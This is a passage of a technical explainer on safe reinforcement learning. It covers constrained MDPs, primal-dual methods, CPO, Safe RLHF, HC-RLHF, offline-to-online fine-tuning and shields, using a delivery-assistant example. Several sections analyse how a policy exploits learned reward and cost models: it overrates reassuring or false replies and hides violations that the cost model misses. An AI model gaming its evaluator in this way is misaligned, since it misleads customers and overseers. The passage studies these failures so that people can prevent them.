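Conformal policy control starts from two finished policies and limits how far one may depart from the other. An operator can also build a cost limit into training, so that the optimiser looks for the best policy among those that respect it. The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. With C(π) for the expected discounted cost of a policy and d for the limit, the problem is to

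maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Linear programming finds an exact solution when the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known. Language models instead need methods that improve a policy in small steps.

### Turning the limit into a price

The usual approach replaces the limit with a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrangian is

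L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ · ( C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy respects the limit, the minimum of L over λ is V(π), at λ = 0. The policy that maximises the minimum of L over λ therefore solves the original problem.

A primal-dual method searches for that policy by alternating two updates. It moves the policy in the direction that increases L, then changes the multiplier to

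max( 0, λ + α · ( C(π) − d ) ),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the delivery assistant refunds at once in a share p of conversations. This solves more problems, so the value is 0.5 + 0.4p, but one immediate refund in five is wrongful, so the cost is 0.2p. With a limit of 0.10, the best share is 0.5. The slope of L in p is 0.4 − 0.2λ, which is zero at λ = 2. Let training start at p = 0.3 with λ already at 2, add the slope to p at each step, and use α = 25:

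| Step | Share refunded at once | Cost (limit 0.10) | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 2 |

Step 6 returns to the starting point, so the cycle repeats forever. The policy reaches the right share at step 2, but the multiplier has fallen to 1 by then, so the policy overshoots. The multiplier rises again only after violations have happened. A smaller α makes the cycle longer, but the share still climbs to about 0.7. Fixing λ at 2 does not help, because every share then gives the same L.

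Over the six steps, the average cost is exactly 0.10 and the average multiplier exactly 2. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that, in theory, this kind of average is guaranteed to converge. The guarantee holds if the method optimises directly over occupancy measures, the distributions of state-action pairs that policies visit. Training instead updates a network's parameters, which makes the problem non-convex, and the simplest proof requires convexity. An operator also normally releases one checkpoint rather than an average, and two of the six here exceed the limit by 40%. Real training usually includes a KL penalty, which tends to damp the swings, but *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that primal-dual methods do not bound the violation during training.

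### Checking the cost before each step

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) applies the trust-region argument to cost as well as reward. Its method, CPO, predicts the candidate's cost as the baseline's cost plus the surrogate change in cost. Each update maximises the surrogate gain in reward, subject to a predicted cost of at most d and an average KL divergence of at most η. In the refund example, the surrogate is exact because the policy does not affect which customers write in. If its cost estimates were accurate, CPO would therefore raise the share from 0.3 to 0.5 and stop there.

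In longer tasks, the surrogate is only an approximation. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting cost:

C(c) ≤ d + √(2η) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the candidate's largest average cost advantage in any state, where cost advantage is the advantage from the performance difference lemma computed with cost instead of reward. With γ = 0.95, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the policy may exceed the limit by up to 5.4. If a conversation's total cost is never above 1, the bound gives no guarantee. Reducing the possible excess to 0.01 would require an η of about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

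The paper also derives an update that provably never breaks the limit, provided the first policy respects it. This update penalizes divergence between the old and new policies, subtracting one penalty from the predicted reward and adding another to the predicted cost. Achiam and colleagues expected its steps to be too small in practice, so CPO drops the penalties and accepts that an update may exceed the limit. They report that CPO trained simulated walking robots while enforcing the limits. CPO's advantage over a multiplier is that it responds to predicted rather than observed violations, but at ordinary settings its worst-case bound is too loose to guarantee that even one update stays within the limit.

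### What an average allows

A policy can meet its limit on expected cost exactly and still do severe harm. Suppose the cost is the harm to a customer in euros, with a limit of €0.10 per conversation. A policy that causes €1 of harm in one of every 10 conversations meets this limit, and so does a policy that causes €1,000 of harm in one of every 10,000. The multiplier penalizes both policies equally, because the Lagrangian includes only the average of the cost.

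Rare harms are also hard to detect. A policy that causes a €1,000 loss for one customer in 5,000 has an average cost of €0.20, twice the limit. A test on 4,000 conversations has a 45% chance of containing no such case. Every observed cost is then zero, so the standard deviation is also zero and the policy passes a t-test at any confidence level.

*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* observes that safe reinforcement learning has mainly studied limits on expected cost rather than on tail risk. A value-at-risk limit caps a high percentile of the cost, for example the cost that only 1% of conversations exceed. That limit would still allow the €1,000 losses here, because they affect only 0.02% of conversations. An operator who cannot accept such a loss even once needs a shield.

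### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) brought this approach to language models. Crowdworkers labeled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to commit a crime can therefore rank higher for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

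The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a separate cost model. Rankings alone do not determine the zero point of the cost, so the cost model is also trained on the safety labels. Each label is treated as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The model is thus trained to give harmful responses a positive cost and safe responses a negative one. The sign of the cost then indicates whether a response is safe, to the extent that the model learned the labels correctly.

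Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replace it with a limit on the average cost. In the second and third rounds of training, the limit was −3.

PPO trains the policy, and a moving average of recent costs is used to update the multiplier λ. Each update changes the logarithm of λ by αλ times the average's excess over the limit. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 8%, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by 0.8%. The penalty is therefore slow to return if a long safe period has shrunk the multiplier.

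The team fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. In each round, people labelled new responses and the team trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts to attack the latest version. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In comparisons, people also judged the final model more helpful. These results are better evidence than a falling cost score because people judged the final responses directly.

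Across the three rounds, the learned cost model ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs in the same order as people did. It correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but about 85% in the later two.

Dai and colleagues also tried fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the changing multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations. This result supports adjusting the weight during training. It does not bound the probability that the finished model exceeds the cost limit, and the method includes no test for this before release.

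### A stricter target and a held-out test

The HC-RLHF method of Chittepu and colleagues adds such a test, following the Seldonian framework. Training a candidate against the exact limit would often produce one that narrowly fails, so the method trains against an inflated cost:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

K is four times the t-test margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the held-out test set. The multipliers are choices that worked well in experiments. With δ = 0.1, a batch of 32 responses and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.97, and nearly all of it comes from the small batch. If the standard deviation is 5 and τ is 0, the training target is an average cost of about −4.8, while the test requires only about −0.1.

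After training, the learned cost model scores the candidate's responses to the held-out prompts, and the candidate passes if a t-test upper bound on the average score is at most zero.

The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of the stated limit τ, so it tests that limit only when τ = 0. For other limits, the operator has to subtract τ from each score first.

The test uses no human judgement, so it certifies only the cost model's average score. If the cost model gives a convincing fraud a score of −5, the fraud makes the candidate more likely to pass. The theorem also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that prompts after release resemble those in the test. The first assumption fails for rare large costs like the €1,000 losses.

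Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B) and measured the failure rate on the smallest. The 30 trials at δ = 0.1 had no failures, which rules out a true failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, just below the permitted 10%. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment gives no evidence that the test rejects bad ones.

In a separate check, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B once for each of five limits. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, again according to the learned cost model. For the two larger models, they also asked GPT-4 to compare the two methods' responses (the appendix names the judge as the smaller GPT-4o mini):

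| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, overall on safety prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall on safety prompts | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The paper reports a similar trend for Qwen2-1.5B but gives no figures. The helpfulness and harmlessness rows are based on 100 prompts each. If the two methods were equally harmless, chance would produce gaps at least as large as these about 6% of the time for LLaMA and 10% for Qwen. Any real gain may come from the stricter target, since Safe RLHF with a lower limit would also train towards lower costs.

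When both Qwen2.5-3B responses counted as safe, the learned reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher in 92% of cases, whereas GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 57%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the prompts differ and the GPT-4 figures include ties, but the gap is still a reason to treat the learned scores with caution.

According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD, a 2026 method by Chittepu and colleagues, addresses the weakness of averages by constraining the distribution of costs instead of its mean.

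### Training on human judgements directly

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) removes the fitted reward and cost models. In each round of its first algorithm, the current policy produces pairs of trajectories from every state. One trajectory starts with a particular action, and the other follows the policy from the beginning. M people say which of the two is more helpful and which is more harmless. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula converts the share of people who prefer one trajectory into a difference in return. For example, if 73% prefer a trajectory, its return is higher by about 1. Averaging these differences over several pairs gives an estimate of the action's advantage.

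The multiplier needs an absolute measure of safety, so the evaluators also label single trajectories as harmless or not. The share labeled harmless gives an estimate of how far the policy is from its limit, again through an assumed formula.

Liu and colleagues prove that, after T updates, both the average shortfall in reward and the violation of the average constraint are of order

1/√T + L · √( ln M / M ) + γ^H / (1 − γ).

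The first term comes from optimisation and the last from cutting trajectories off after H steps. The middle term is the error from asking only M evaluators, and more updates do not reduce it. L measures how much a small change in the vote share can change the estimated return, and it can be very large when nearly everyone agrees. If returns can differ by 10, as they can at γ = 0.9 with rewards between 0 and 1, L is about 22,000 under Bradley-Terry. With 256 evaluators, the middle term is then about 3,200, ignoring any constants omitted from the order notation.

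The guarantee also covers the average over all T policies. The refund cycle satisfies such a guarantee, although the policy exceeds the limit a third of the time.

The experiment used a simulated problem with 10 states, 4 actions and simulated evaluators. Increasing the number of evaluators per question from 16 to 64 improved the first algorithm's reward, but increasing it to 256 added almost nothing. With 64 evaluators, one round of comparisons for all 40 state-action pairs takes 5,120 judgements. A second algorithm compares the current policy with a randomly perturbed version, so it doesn't need a list of states. However, its proven convergence rate is slower, at 1/T^(1/4), and it also converged more slowly in the experiment.

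The constraint here concerns what people judge harmful. But a language model has far too many states for the first algorithm, and Liu and colleagues leave tests on realistic language-model tasks to future work.

### Capping the evaluator's score

Moskovitz and colleagues keep the learned evaluators but use constraints to stop the policy from pushing their scores too high. They use the term "proxy point" for the score beyond which further increases lower true quality. They tested this on a GPT-2 model that continues everyday dialogues. One score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Because human ratings were too expensive, they approximated true quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and diversity.

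To find the proxy points, they trained models on one score at a time without a KL penalty and measured quality during training. Quality rose and then fell for both scores, and each score's proxy point is its value where quality peaked. They then fitted a smooth surface to the pooled measurements to predict quality from both scores, and took the scores at its highest point as the caps. These caps differed from the two single-score peaks because the scores are correlated.

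This procedure requires several complete training runs. A version that takes less compute uses only one run, measures quality periodically, and uses a gradient-free search algorithm to choose the next pair of caps.

One method maximises the scores while keeping each at or below its cap. Another keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each score to equal its cap. This equality constraint allows the multiplier to become negative and push a score back down after it exceeds its cap. If the constraint only required a score to reach its cap, the multiplier would fall to zero once the score did so, and the score could keep rising as a side effect of improving the other score. The paper reports that its constrained methods improved evaluation performance.

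*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a reward model built on a language model. It repeated the search for the proxy point several times and kept the most conservative value. It measured quality with a "gold" model, so the cap depended on a second evaluator.

A cap on the judge score is useful only if trusted measurements show where true value peaks. In the example with reassuring replies, true value falls from the first update, so the correct cap is the baseline's own judge score of 0.55. The cap may also not transfer to a new run, because an assistant can reach an average score of 0.70 either by solving more problems or by reassuring more customers.

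## The switch from offline training to online fine-tuning

A policy trained on logs often gets worse when it starts learning from live interaction, and it sometimes loses everything it learned offline. Much of this decline comes from the caution that makes offline training work.

### Why offline methods are pessimistic

Many methods train a Q-function, Q(s, a), which predicts the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Training pulls each prediction towards a target that combines the observed reward with the network's own prediction for the next step:

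r + γ · Q(s′, a′).

The next action a′ comes from the new policy, which may choose actions that the logs do not contain. The network's Q-values for those actions are unreliable, and a policy that maximises Q favours actions whose values are too high. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an online learner can correct such an error by trying the action. In offline training, the error remains and spreads to the values of earlier steps through the targets.

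Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

α · ( average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions ).

In the one-step case, with a separate entry for each action, minimising the total gives

Q(a) = average observed reward − α · ( importance ratio − 1 ).

In the two-reply example, the candidate's ratios are 5 for reassuring replies and 0.56 for ordinary ones. For now, the scores are assumed to be true rewards. With α = 0.05, the estimate for reassuring replies falls from 0.89 to 0.69 and the estimate for ordinary replies rises from 0.51 to 0.53, so the candidate's average falls from 0.70 to 0.61. Kumar and colleagues prove that this average is below the policy's true value with high probability if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, although estimates for individual replies can still be too high.

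The theorem assumes that every action appears in the logs. If the estimates were stored in a table, the penalty could lower the estimate for an absent action without limit. A neural network ties that estimate to those of similar actions, so it is hard to predict how far the estimate will fall.

### Why performance drops

Low estimates do no harm offline as long as they rank the actions correctly. Live data break the ranking because they correct some estimates before others. Suppose that in some situation the reply the assistant learned offline works 60% of the time, but CQL predicts only 0.2. The assistant then tries a different reply that works 40% of the time. After enough trials, the network predicts 0.4 for the new reply and still predicts 0.2 for the better one, so the policy switches to the worse reply.

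*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a simulated pick-and-place task, CQL's values were far below the true returns and jumped when online training began. The policy recovered while the values moved to the right scale.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) identified another cause in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. The live policy reaches states and actions that the logs lack, and the network's low value estimates for them enter the targets for familiar actions. If looking up an order leads to a state worth 0.6 that the network rates at 0.1, the target for the lookup becomes 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 instead of 0.57. A method that keeps its penalty during live training lowers the estimates further, which Zhou and colleagues call a downward spiral.

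When Zhou and colleagues discarded the offline data at the switch, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), another offline method, fell to nearly 0% success on a simulated kitchen task and never recovered. Prediction errors grew on the old data but stayed small on the new data, so an operator who monitored only the live prediction error would have missed the failure.

### Calibrated values

Cal-QL changes one term of CQL's penalty. It replaces Q(s, a) for the policy's actions with

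max( Q(s, a), V_ref(s) ),

where V_ref is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the logs. The penalty stops lowering an estimate once it falls below the reference value. In the example above, a baseline that solves 50% of cases would keep the prediction near 0.5, so the reply that works 40% of the time would no longer look better. A reply that works 55% of the time still would, so the policy can slip back towards the baseline's level. With neural networks, even this floor holds only approximately.

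Nakamoto and colleagues tested 11 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics. Regret here is the average shortfall during online training, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an ordinary online method without a pessimism penalty.

| Method | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL offline, then SAC | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
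| SAC with offline data, no pre-training | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Some tasks had large losses that don't show in the averages. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Calibration helped most when the logs covered a narrow range of behaviour, as logs from a single customer-service policy probably do. With diverse logs, CQL's values were already on a sensible scale and the two methods performed alike.

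### Keeping or discarding the logs

Reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD), described in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023), skips offline training. It starts with an untrained policy and fills half of every training batch with logged data and half with live data. It uses many Q-networks and several updates per live step. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network, limits how large a prediction for an unfamiliar action can become. The paper reports results up to 2.5 times better than earlier methods. But the method requires deploying an untrained policy, which rules it out for an assistant that already serves customers.

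Zhou and colleagues keep the trained policy and discard the logs instead. Their method, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), works as follows:

1. Load the policy and Q-function from offline training.
2. Let the policy act for 5,000 steps without changing it, and store the results.
3. Continue with an ordinary online method that has no pessimism penalty, training only on live data, including those from step 2.

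WSRL collects its warm-up data with the offline-trained policy, so the Q-function trains on states that the policy will visit early in fine-tuning. These data worked better than the same number of steps from the offline dataset. WSRL's performance still dipped after the switch, but it recovered quickly and then outperformed methods that kept the whole offline dataset, including RLPD. Without the warm-up, WSRL performed worse or varied much more between runs.

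This result partly changes the lesson drawn from Cal-QL. Without the logs, Cal-QL's performance also dropped, and it had difficulty improving beyond its offline level. Keeping the old data stabilised the switch, but continued pessimistic training on that data slowed later progress. Removing the pessimism penalty is not enough either, since the combination of CQL and SAC in the table removed it and lost a third of its score. WSRL also used ten Q-networks, layer normalisation and four updates per step, so the warm-up alone does not explain its result.

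On a real robot that inserts a block with pegs into a frame, WSRL raised success from 13 of 20 attempts to 20 of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A robot version of RLPD scored 0 of 20 after 50 minutes. This was only one task, and neither method bounds how badly the policy might behave during training.

### Keeping the offline policy

An operator can also leave the offline policy intact and train a new one beside it. In jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), the old policy acts for the first part of each episode and the new one acts for the rest. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, JSRL matched WSRL on robot-hand tasks but did much worse on maze and kitchen tasks. They suspect it did worse because it does not keep the trained Q-function.

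The old policy protects customers only during the steps it controls. A stricter fallback would return all customers to it if the learner became worse, but the operator can detect the decline only after some customers have had worse service. With 500 conversations from each policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.055 on each policy's average success rate at δ = 0.05. The learner's measured success rate would have to be at least 11 percentage points lower than the old policy's before its upper bound fell below the old policy's lower bound.

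### Costs that look too low

Cost estimates, unlike reward estimates, should err on the high side, because underestimating harm is dangerous. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that searching all possible actions for the safest one underestimates the hazard, since the search includes actions absent from the data. Suppose ten such actions all have a true cost of 0.30, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 0.15 on average.

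Logs from a careful baseline make this harder, because they contain few violations to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies logs with no violations and relies on a description of the constraint to compensate. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that logs may also contain few examples near the limit, where a small error in cost is enough to cause a violation. They discard logged trajectories over the limit and relabel the rest as if each one's total cost had equaled the limit, so that the policy learns to act under that limit from all the safe data. The method met the limit in 35 of 38 simulated tasks.

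In the refund example, the limit of 0.10 allows immediate refunds in half of all conversations. If one in five immediate refunds is wrongful but the estimate from the logs is only one in ten, offline training will choose immediate refunds in every conversation. The assistant then goes live with a wrongful refund rate of 0.20, twice the limit.

There is some evidence that precision matters less than this suggests. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that violations rose only slightly when its cost estimator was trained for 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps. But a less-trained estimator does not necessarily underestimate costs, and this method learns entirely offline.

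### The multiplier at the switch

Offline training also produces a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalized. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that biased cost estimates lead to a wrong multiplier, which makes the policy either unsafe or too cautious. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating each policy's cost from the logs and choose the multiplier from a few fixed values, as few as two. Neither method addresses which value online fine-tuning should start from.

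Suppose the assistant goes live with the ideal refund share of 0.5, for which the right multiplier is 2. The table applies the same update rule as before, once with the multiplier reset to 0 and once with a value of 10 carried over from offline training:

| Live update | Share after a reset to 0 | Cost | Share after carrying over 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
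| 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The reset causes a violation of the limit at once, even though the policy was perfect. The high multiplier stops immediate refunds for four updates, but it falls to zero during those updates and then allows a violation too.

Real mismatches can be far larger. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, found that one offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500 on a task where online training needed about 0.65. Starting the multiplier at 0 led to substantial constraint violations.

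Before online training, Marvel retrains the reward and cost estimates on the logged data, keeping the offline policy fixed and dropping the pessimism penalty. On one task, this raised the rank correlation between estimated and measured cost from 0.17 to 0.83 for logged actions. For random actions, the correlation rose from −0.25 but reached only 0.36. During online training, Marvel sets the multiplier from the current excess over the cost limit, the accumulated excess and any recent rise in cost, whereas the standard update uses only the accumulated excess.

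The next table shows return and cost after the first fifth of online training, with a cost limit of 20. "Warm start" continues from the offline policy and estimates without realigning them. Every method uses Marvel's multiplier control.

| Task | Offline policy | Warm start | JSRL | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 55 / 0 | −8 / 138 | 580 / 19 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 73 / 71 | 2 / 36 | 331 / 19 |
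| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 1,696 / 181 | 0 / 0 | 1,344 / 19 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 384 / 64 | −186 / 141 | 538 / 17 |
| CarRun, other offline method | 270 / 17 | 399 / 38 | 125 / 84 | 410 / 60 |

Warm start was too cautious on BallCircle, and its cost reached nine times the limit on HalfCheetah, so better control of the multiplier does not make up for poor estimates. In the last row, the offline policy was within the limit, but Marvel's cost was three times the limit after 300 live episodes. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that Marvel's cost stays below the limit in all environments, although it was within the limit, at 19, by the end of training. They also mention an initial spike in cost, which occurred before these figures were taken.

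*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) adds protection during online fine-tuning. It describes an offline phase that trains a task policy, a recovery policy and a model that predicts what happens next, followed by an online phase that limits the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

### When an evaluator scores the new behaviour

In Marvel's experiments, the simulator returns the true reward and cost of whatever the policy tries. Online fine-tuning can therefore correct mistakes learned offline, even if customers receive some bad replies in the process. This advantage disappears when the reward comes from an evaluator trained on the offline data, because trying a new reply yields only the evaluator's score.

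Suppose the assistant promises that the courier will arrive in five minutes, a reply that appears nowhere in the logs. The reply's true value is 0.2, CQL's conservative estimate was 0.3, and the evaluator scores it 0.9. If online trials returned true rewards, a few dozen would bring the estimate close to 0.2 and the policy would drop the reply. Because the evaluator scores them instead, the same trials raise the estimate to 0.9, much further from the true value, and the policy adopts the reply.

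Exploration steers the policy toward the evaluator's errors, because among new kinds of reply that are equally good, the policy moves to the one the evaluator overrates most. Offline pessimism had kept the policy near replies like those the evaluator learned from. WSRL's third step removes that protection, which is reasonable when the environment supplies the rewards. Cal-QL's floor does not replace the protection, because the floor prevents estimates that are too low. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps some of the protection during live training, but it slows changes to the policy.

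Online fine-tuning also fails to correct cost violations when the learned cost model repeats the errors in the logs. In the earlier example, the assistant refunds everyone immediately because the logs understate wrongful refunds by half. With true costs, the measured cost would be 0.20, above the limit of 0.10, and the multiplier would start to rise. A cost model trained on the same logs would estimate the cost at 0.10, so the multiplier would stay where it was and the violation would continue.

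Oracle labels can reveal these errors if they cover the new behaviour. When a new kind of reply makes up 1% of live conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. An operator can use the same labelling budget better by checking the replies least likely under the policy that generated the logs.

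## Blocking unsafe actions while the policy learns

Oracle labels identify a bad reply only after a customer has received it, and the cost limit in a CMDP applies to an average, so it can be met even when some replies are harmful. A shield checks each action before it takes effect, so it can protect customers starting with the first live update, even if performance drops when training moves from offline to live. How well it protects them depends on how well it predicts the consequences of each action.

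### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a shield in four steps:

1. Write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "always", so G(not pit) requires a robot never to enter a pit.
2. Describe the environment with a coarse model that lists every possible outcome of each action. The model needs no probabilities, but it must not omit anything that can really happen.
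3. Find the winning region, which contains the states from which the system can obey the rule forever, however the environment responds.
4. Allow an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

A robot moves along a row of five cells, A to E, with a pit at E. It can stay, move left or move right, but the floor is slippery, so a move carries it one or two cells. Cell D slopes towards the pit, so the robot may slide in from there whatever it does. The algorithm for finding the winning region starts with every cell except the pit, then repeatedly removes any cell where every action might lead outside the set. It removes D, then stops with A, B and C, because the robot can always stay in any of them.

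| Cell | Stay | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed (ends in B or C) |
| B | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked (could end in D) |
| C | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked (could end in D or E) |

The shield blocks the move right from B, although that move cannot reach the pit directly. If the reward is at C, the robot has to go back to A and wait for a long slide.

One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second can flow in while none flows out, so the shield blocks the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

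A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It also works for a policy that can't be retrained.

The delivery assistant could use a shield for its tool calls. A rule might forbid issuing a refund before looking up the order, or issuing a second refund for the same order. The order record contains the facts needed to check these rules, so the shield needs no model of what customers will write. It cannot detect misleading replies, because nobody has a complete formal model of what makes a reply misleading.

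### Credit for a replaced action

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the learner credits the reward to the replacement action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat the rejected action. The learner can penalize it, which teaches the policy to avoid it, or give it the same reward as the replacement.

Under the second rule, a policy in cell B that proposes moving right gets the reward for whatever the shield does instead. Training therefore doesn't discourage the proposal, and if the operator removes the shield, the robot may slide into D. Penalties discourage such proposals but do not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. The shield must therefore stay on after training, with or without penalties, and a release test should evaluate the policy and shield together. Importance ratios for that test must use the probabilities of the executed actions, including the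 shield's replacements.

Penalties can also make the result worse. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, the learner settled on the best path only when it ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty for rejected ones. In a driving simulation, the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The shields for the grids used exact models of the environment, so those tests do not show what happens when the model is wrong.

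### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In an uncertain environment, this can rule out nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the risk of each action instead, meaning the probability of an eventual violation if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action if

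s · (risk of the action) ≤ lowest risk of any available action,

where s is between 0 and 1. At s = 0.5, an action may carry at most twice the lowest risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a move. In the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, shielded learners had fewer violations and performed better than unshielded ones. The risks came from a model of the other agents' behaviour, learned from observation, and are only as good as that model.

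This rule does not limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with three steps. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk, and a shortcut at each of the first two adds a separate 10% risk. Taking only one shortcut gives a total risk of 19%. At s = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts, because each check assumes the agent will be careful from then on. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 27.1%, which would exceed a limit of 20%.

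Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door that leads to failure. A policy that takes the bad door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. In either room, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in the other. Blocking the bad door may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, while allowing it in both rooms may let through a policy that always fails.

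The solution is to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. The shield at first allows only the safest actions, then adds choices from a log one at a time, as long as the worst policy it would allow stays within the limit. In the example, it could allow the bad door in the left room, but then never in the right room. The operator can update the shield between episodes but not during one, because a shield updated during an episode could allow the bad door in whichever room the agent entered, and every episode would fail. In the experiments, these shields were much more permissive than other safe shields, but they can need a large log.

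*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses a soft shield, which multiplies each action's probability by its probability of being safe, then renormalises. In the earlier three-reply example, reweighting reduces the optimised policy's immediate refunds from 50% to 43% of replies and its overall violation rate from 18% to 16%. If the safety probabilities are right, the method never increases the risk at a given step, but it doesn't keep that risk below any set limit.

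When no action meets the shield's usual safety threshold, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any action whose safety is within a fixed margin of the safest action's. This lets the agent keep acting, but those actions fall below the threshold.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Failure-Aware RL* (FARL) replaces the formal model with a learned world model. Before each action during online fine-tuning, the world model predicts a few steps ahead and estimates the discounted risk of a failure. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts in place of the task policy to avoid the failure. The world model and recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns.

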